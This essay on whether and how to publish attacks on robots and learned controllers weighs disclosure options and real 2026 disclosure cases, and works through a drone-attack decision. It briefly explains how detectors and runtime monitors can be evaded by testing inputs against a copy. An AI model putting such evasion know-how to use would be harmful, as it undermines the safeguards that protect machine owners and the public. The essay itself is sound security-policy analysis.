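Attackers gain little from a published attack if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, or if they can't apply what they read. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to use an attack but not to discover it. Releasing code extends the zone to less skilled people. Publishing an insight that only a few experts could have had extends it to highly skilled people who would otherwise have missed it.

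Researchers sometimes defend publishing an attack by saying that another group would soon have published it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because the others might, all ten will publish, even if every group would have preferred the attack to stay private.

Defenders gain from the publication of an attack if they learn something new from it, enough people then work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can reach the machines at a reasonable cost. Flaws in ordinary software mostly meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

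Flaws in physical systems can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect to publish flaws.

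Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which can't be patched. That reason hardly applies to motors, so attacks on controllers need a separate assessment.

### How the factors apply to machines

| Factor | Missing login on a robot | Optimised attack on a learned policy |
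|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Probably, because it is easy to look for | Few have the skill, or a reason to try |
| Could they use it? | Often with little more than a phone or laptop | Only with access to the commands, and often a copy of the policy |
| Would defenders learn something? | Yes, about that product | Yes, about many controllers |
| Is there a good fix? | Yes, add the login | Partly, through training and independent limits |
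| How does the fix spread? | Through the cloud or new firmware | By retraining and retesting each policy, or changing hardware |

Robots seem harder to fix than software. In the robot vulnerability database, about half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Poor record-keeping by robot makers may explain some of the gap.

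Where the fix has to go matters more than whether the machine has moving parts. A company can change a setting in its cloud service and protect every robot within minutes. Firmware updates take longer because owners have to install them. Suppose 1,000 robots need an update, and each week a tenth of the remaining owners install it. After ten weeks, $1{,}000 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 349, are still vulnerable. A researcher who publishes the method on the day of the update exposes nearly three times as many robots as one who waits ten weeks. If the fix is a new relay or motor drive, many machines may keep the flaw until they are scrapped.

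Defenders often need less information than attackers. A fixed speed limit in a motor drive works no matter how the attacker calculated the commands. To choose that limit, an engineer needs to know how large a change makes the machine fail, but not how to find that change. Publishing results without code can therefore provide much of the protection at less risk. The main exceptions are adversarial training and tests of learned policies, which need the attack itself or one equally strong.

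Information about defences can also help attackers. Grover, a language model from 2019, wrote fake news articles and could also detect them. Its developers found that articles which got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Publishing a runtime monitor for drones carries the same risk, since an attacker could test harmful commands on a copy until one went undetected. Keeping the monitor secret helps only until someone takes a drone apart to copy it.

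### A method, a tool and a flaw in a product

Debates about "publishing an attack" tend to lump together three kinds of release that carry different risks.

It is usually better to publish a general attack method shown in simulation, such as the look-ahead attack on Lunar Lander. Such a method exposes a weakness that many policies share, so there is no single manufacturer to warn. Publication gives testers a harder test for many controllers, while an attacker would still need access to a real machine's commands and would have to adapt the method to that machine.

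That judgement may change as manufacturers close the easier routes, and nobody can withdraw a paper that has been public for ten years. Authors should therefore consider future machines as well as those in use now.

A working tool is a program that connects to a real type of machine, finds the harmful commands and sends them. It adds little understanding for someone who has read the paper, but it removes the need for most of the skill an attack requires. Testers benefit from having the program, because few laboratories will rebuild a complicated attack from scratch, but the researchers can give it to them on request without posting it publicly.

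Such restrictions have drawbacks and may not last. For several months, Grover's developers sent the larger versions of their model only to researchers who asked by email. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students built and released their own version to show how easy it was. Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions, while the Shark flaw came from someone who publishes under a pseudonym.

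A flaw in a named product puts identifiable owners at risk, often from attackers with little skill, but the manufacturer can fix it. Coordinated disclosure was designed for this case. The researcher tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Publishing after the fix still helps, because owners can check their machines and other manufacturers can look for the same mistake.

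The main options are:

| Option | What the public gets | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Method, results and code | General methods with a good defence | Less skilled attackers can use it |
| Delayed release | The same, after a fix or deadline | Flaws in named products | Some owners won't have installed the fix |
| Results without code | The weakness, its severity and possible defences | General methods with only a partial defence | Others can rebuild the attack, and checking the results is harder |
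| Private report | Nothing for now | The first step for any product flaw | The maker may do nothing |
| Withholding | Nothing, or a bare warning | Severe attacks with no defence | Owners stay unprepared if attackers find it too |

Shevlane and Dafoe also list datasets and trained networks among the things researchers can release or withhold. Releasing the weights of the adversary that Lee and colleagues trained to steer robots would save an attacker the training, though the saving would be much smaller than for a large language model.

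### Three disclosures in 2026

Coordinated disclosure went differently for three of the robots whose flaws became public in 2026.

| | Unitree G1 | Shark vacuums | Vision 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found or reported | Cloud flaw found in May | Reported 1 March | No date published |
| Cloud fix | Between 1 July and 6 August | 20 July | None reported |
| Details public | 27 August | 13 July | 27 July |
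| Firmware fix | 1 September, unconfirmed | Not needed | None reported |

The G1 disclosure came closest to the ideal. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree paid Olivier Laflamme, who found the flaws, $5,000 for the two attacks. Laflamme was very pleased with how the company worked with him. The cloud fix stopped the Bluetooth attack in the form he had demonstrated, but errors remained in the robot's own software. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed firmware version that removed them. The new firmware came out four days later, so in hindsight, waiting slightly longer to publish would have done little harm. Laflamme may not have known when to expect the firmware.

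Unitree had handled an earlier report much worse. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025) describes how researchers spent months trying to reach the company. Setting up an email address for security reports took two weeks of discussion. The researchers published their findings on 20 September 2025 with the flaws still in the firmware. Nine days later, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update. The public embarrassment may have made the company more responsive in 2026, but the improvement could have other causes.

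Shark's case is better evidence that publication can hurry a manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives the account of tokay0, the researcher who found the flaw. SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged his report on 12 March and told him on 27 April that it was under review. On 3 July it promised to give him a completion date by 10 July, but it did not. He published on 13 July, 134 days after his report and past the 90 days that CyberInsider describes as standard. The fix followed within a week.

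A technical reason for SharkNinja's delay of more than four months is hard to see. The repair was only a change to permissions in the company's own cloud account, and DJI had fixed a similar flaw in its vacuums within weeks. Still, SharkNinja may have been about to fix the flaw anyway, given its promise in early July.

The researcher also published the technique while hundreds of thousands of vacuums were still vulnerable. A public warning that named the product and described the missed deadlines might have put the same pressure on SharkNinja without instructing attackers. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw that week. Releasing the technique before the fix would be much harder to defend if the machine could seriously injure someone.

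A deadline or an official advisory may not lead to a repair, as happened with the Vision 60 robot. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, coordinated the disclosure and stated that no solution had been reported. In early December, more than four months later, there was still no public sign of one. These flaws were the second set disclosed in the robot within a year. INCIBE had published three others in October 2025, including one that let an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control.

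Publishing without a fix was still reasonable, because an owner who knows about the flaws can keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi and keep the robot away from people, and a buyer can demand a repair before ordering. INCIBE gave attackers less help by describing the weaknesses without supplying an attack program, although attackers need little explanation to exploit a missing login. The advisory would be more useful if it included the date the manufacturer first heard of the flaws, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the company had four weeks or a year to respond.

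These cases can't show how often private reports work, because a flaw that a manufacturer fixes quietly may never become public.

### What capable AI changes

AI that finds flaws weakens the case for secrecy. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. With people guiding it, the agent found 38 flaws, and they estimated that it worked about three to five times faster than experts. They conclude that attackers' lack of specialist knowledge can no longer be relied on to protect robots.

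The company behind the study develops the agent, and the times were not controlled measurements. The paper also claims that finding these flaws would once have taken months, yet a separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. This makes the agent seem less remarkable. It also makes the case for secrecy seem even weaker, because keeping quiet about a robot's flaws protects nobody for long if a few people can find them that quickly.

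The developers of Linux have already changed their rules for reporting security bugs. Their guide, *Security bugs*, says that any bug found with AI should be treated as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. The developers also ask people not to publish a reproducer (a program that triggers the bug) but to offer it to the maintainers privately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list...*, another reason for the change was that researchers kept sending the same bugs to a private list where they couldn't see one another's reports, and the maintainers wasted time on duplicates.

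This compromise is sensible for robots too, but a robot maker may need months to distribute a fix, whereas Linux developers can often do so quickly. Even when several researchers have found a flaw, some would-be attackers may not know about it, so a public announcement can still do harm while the machines remain unrepaired.

The same AI also helps people turn a paper into an attack tool. A reader who couldn't have programmed an attack in 2020 may now be able to produce one by describing the published algorithm to a coding assistant. Leaving out the code therefore delays attackers less than it used to.

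Whether AI has made publication more dangerous depends on whether it reduces the skill needed to apply a published attack faster than the skill needed to discover one. Suppose skill runs from 0 to 100, and that without AI a person needs 60 to apply a published attack and 90 to discover it. Publication then helps people between 60 and 90. If AI lowers the two thresholds to 20 and 70, publication helps people between 20 and 70, a wider range that probably contains far more people. If AI lowers them to 20 and 25, almost anyone who could use the paper could find the attack without it, so secrecy achieves very little.

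For missing logins and similar errors, the gap already seems narrow. It is probably wider for optimised attacks on learned policies, because the attacker has to build a simulator, obtain or imitate the policy, and recognise a good result. Nobody appears to have measured this. A research team could measure it cheaply by asking an AI agent to find an attack on a simulated controller, first without the unpublished paper and then with it. If the agent does about as well without the paper, withholding the paper has little value.

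### Announcing a finding without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

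A bare announcement was useful because defenders could already act on it. They could switch to newer encryption standards, which don't share the weaknesses, and both companies moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. A similar warning could help drone owners if they were able to turn on authentication, for example, or keep the drone away from crowds, but a warning that people can't act on mostly spreads alarm.

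Anthropic had made a different choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and noted that the attacks affected no system in use. The two releases differ much as an attack on a simulated controller differs from an attack on drones that people are flying.

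Withholding the method makes a claim hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. Outsiders couldn't do that in December. Vague announcements can also cause trouble. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets. A researcher who withholds an attack on a drone can reduce both problems by having an independent laboratory reproduce the attack in private and by stating clearly which drones are affected.

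The joint statement draws on *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, an essay that the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published the day before (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to protect them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

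Her distinction applies well to machines. A team can keep looking for attacks on learned controllers, and testing safeguards against them, without making the most dangerous results public. The two companies had direct contact with the US government, but a small university group may need a national agency like INCIBE to reach the right people.

### A decision worked through

Suppose a university team develops an attack that makes a drone's learned controller fly the drone to a place the attacker chooses. In simulation, the attack succeeds in 80% of flights against policies trained with a common algorithm. The attacker needs access to the commands and a copy of the policy. A fixed limit on how far the drone may tilt cuts the success rate to 30%.

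The team also tries the attack on a tethered, commercially available drone. It writes a program to send the altered commands by radio and finds that the drone accepts them without checking who sent them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) describes the same weakness in a real machine, the Vision 60, whose command link used a protocol based on a widely documented one.

The team now has a general method, a working radio program and a flaw in a named product, and can treat each separately. It should report the flaw to the manufacturer at once and agree on a publication date, perhaps in 90 days. If the manufacturer doesn't answer, the team can ask a national agency to intervene. The team should share the radio program only with the manufacturer and with laboratories that test drones. The paper about the method shouldn't identify the drone until the manufacturer has fixed the radio link.

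That leaves the method. The team could estimate how many attacks people will attempt over the next five years under each option, and what share of them defenders will stop. All the figures here are invented:

| Option for the method | Attempts | Share stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Results without code | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Full release | 30 | 60% | 12 |

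Publishing the results without code is the best option, because it prompts manufacturers to add the tilt limit and helps attackers only a little. The paper should report how large a change makes the drone fail, which safeguards the team tested and how well each one worked. It should leave out the code, the trained adversary and the settings that made the attack efficient. Reviewers can examine these in confidence.

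Different estimates would change the decision. If neither the tilt limit nor any other defence worked, so that defenders stopped only 10% of attacks under every option, 9 attacks would succeed with withholding, 10.8 with publishing results without code, and 27 with full release. Withholding would be best, but only narrowly. If instead attackers already had an equally good tool, they would make 30 attempts under every option. The successes would be 27, 15 and 12 respectively, and full release would be best.

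If each successful attack killed someone instead of breaking a drone, every figure in the last column would matter more, but that alone would not change their order. The team would, however, need much better evidence for its estimates. It should also give more weight to attacks in the first months, before the tilt limit reaches most drones, which could justify delaying the paper until manufacturers have had time to install the limit.

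Other discoveries would also change the plan:

| New fact | Change to the decision |
|---|---|
| Someone is already using the attack on real drones | Warn owners immediately and publish ways to detect it |
| The manufacturer can fix the radio link only by replacing hardware | Warn owners, but keep the technique private for much longer |
| The manufacturer misses the agreed date | Publish the flaw and the timeline, without the radio program |
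| An AI agent finds the same attack without the paper | Release more, since secrecy protects little |
| The attack also defeats the tilt limit | Share it privately with defence researchers before publishing |
| Every affected drone flies only in closed test areas | Release the code with the paper |
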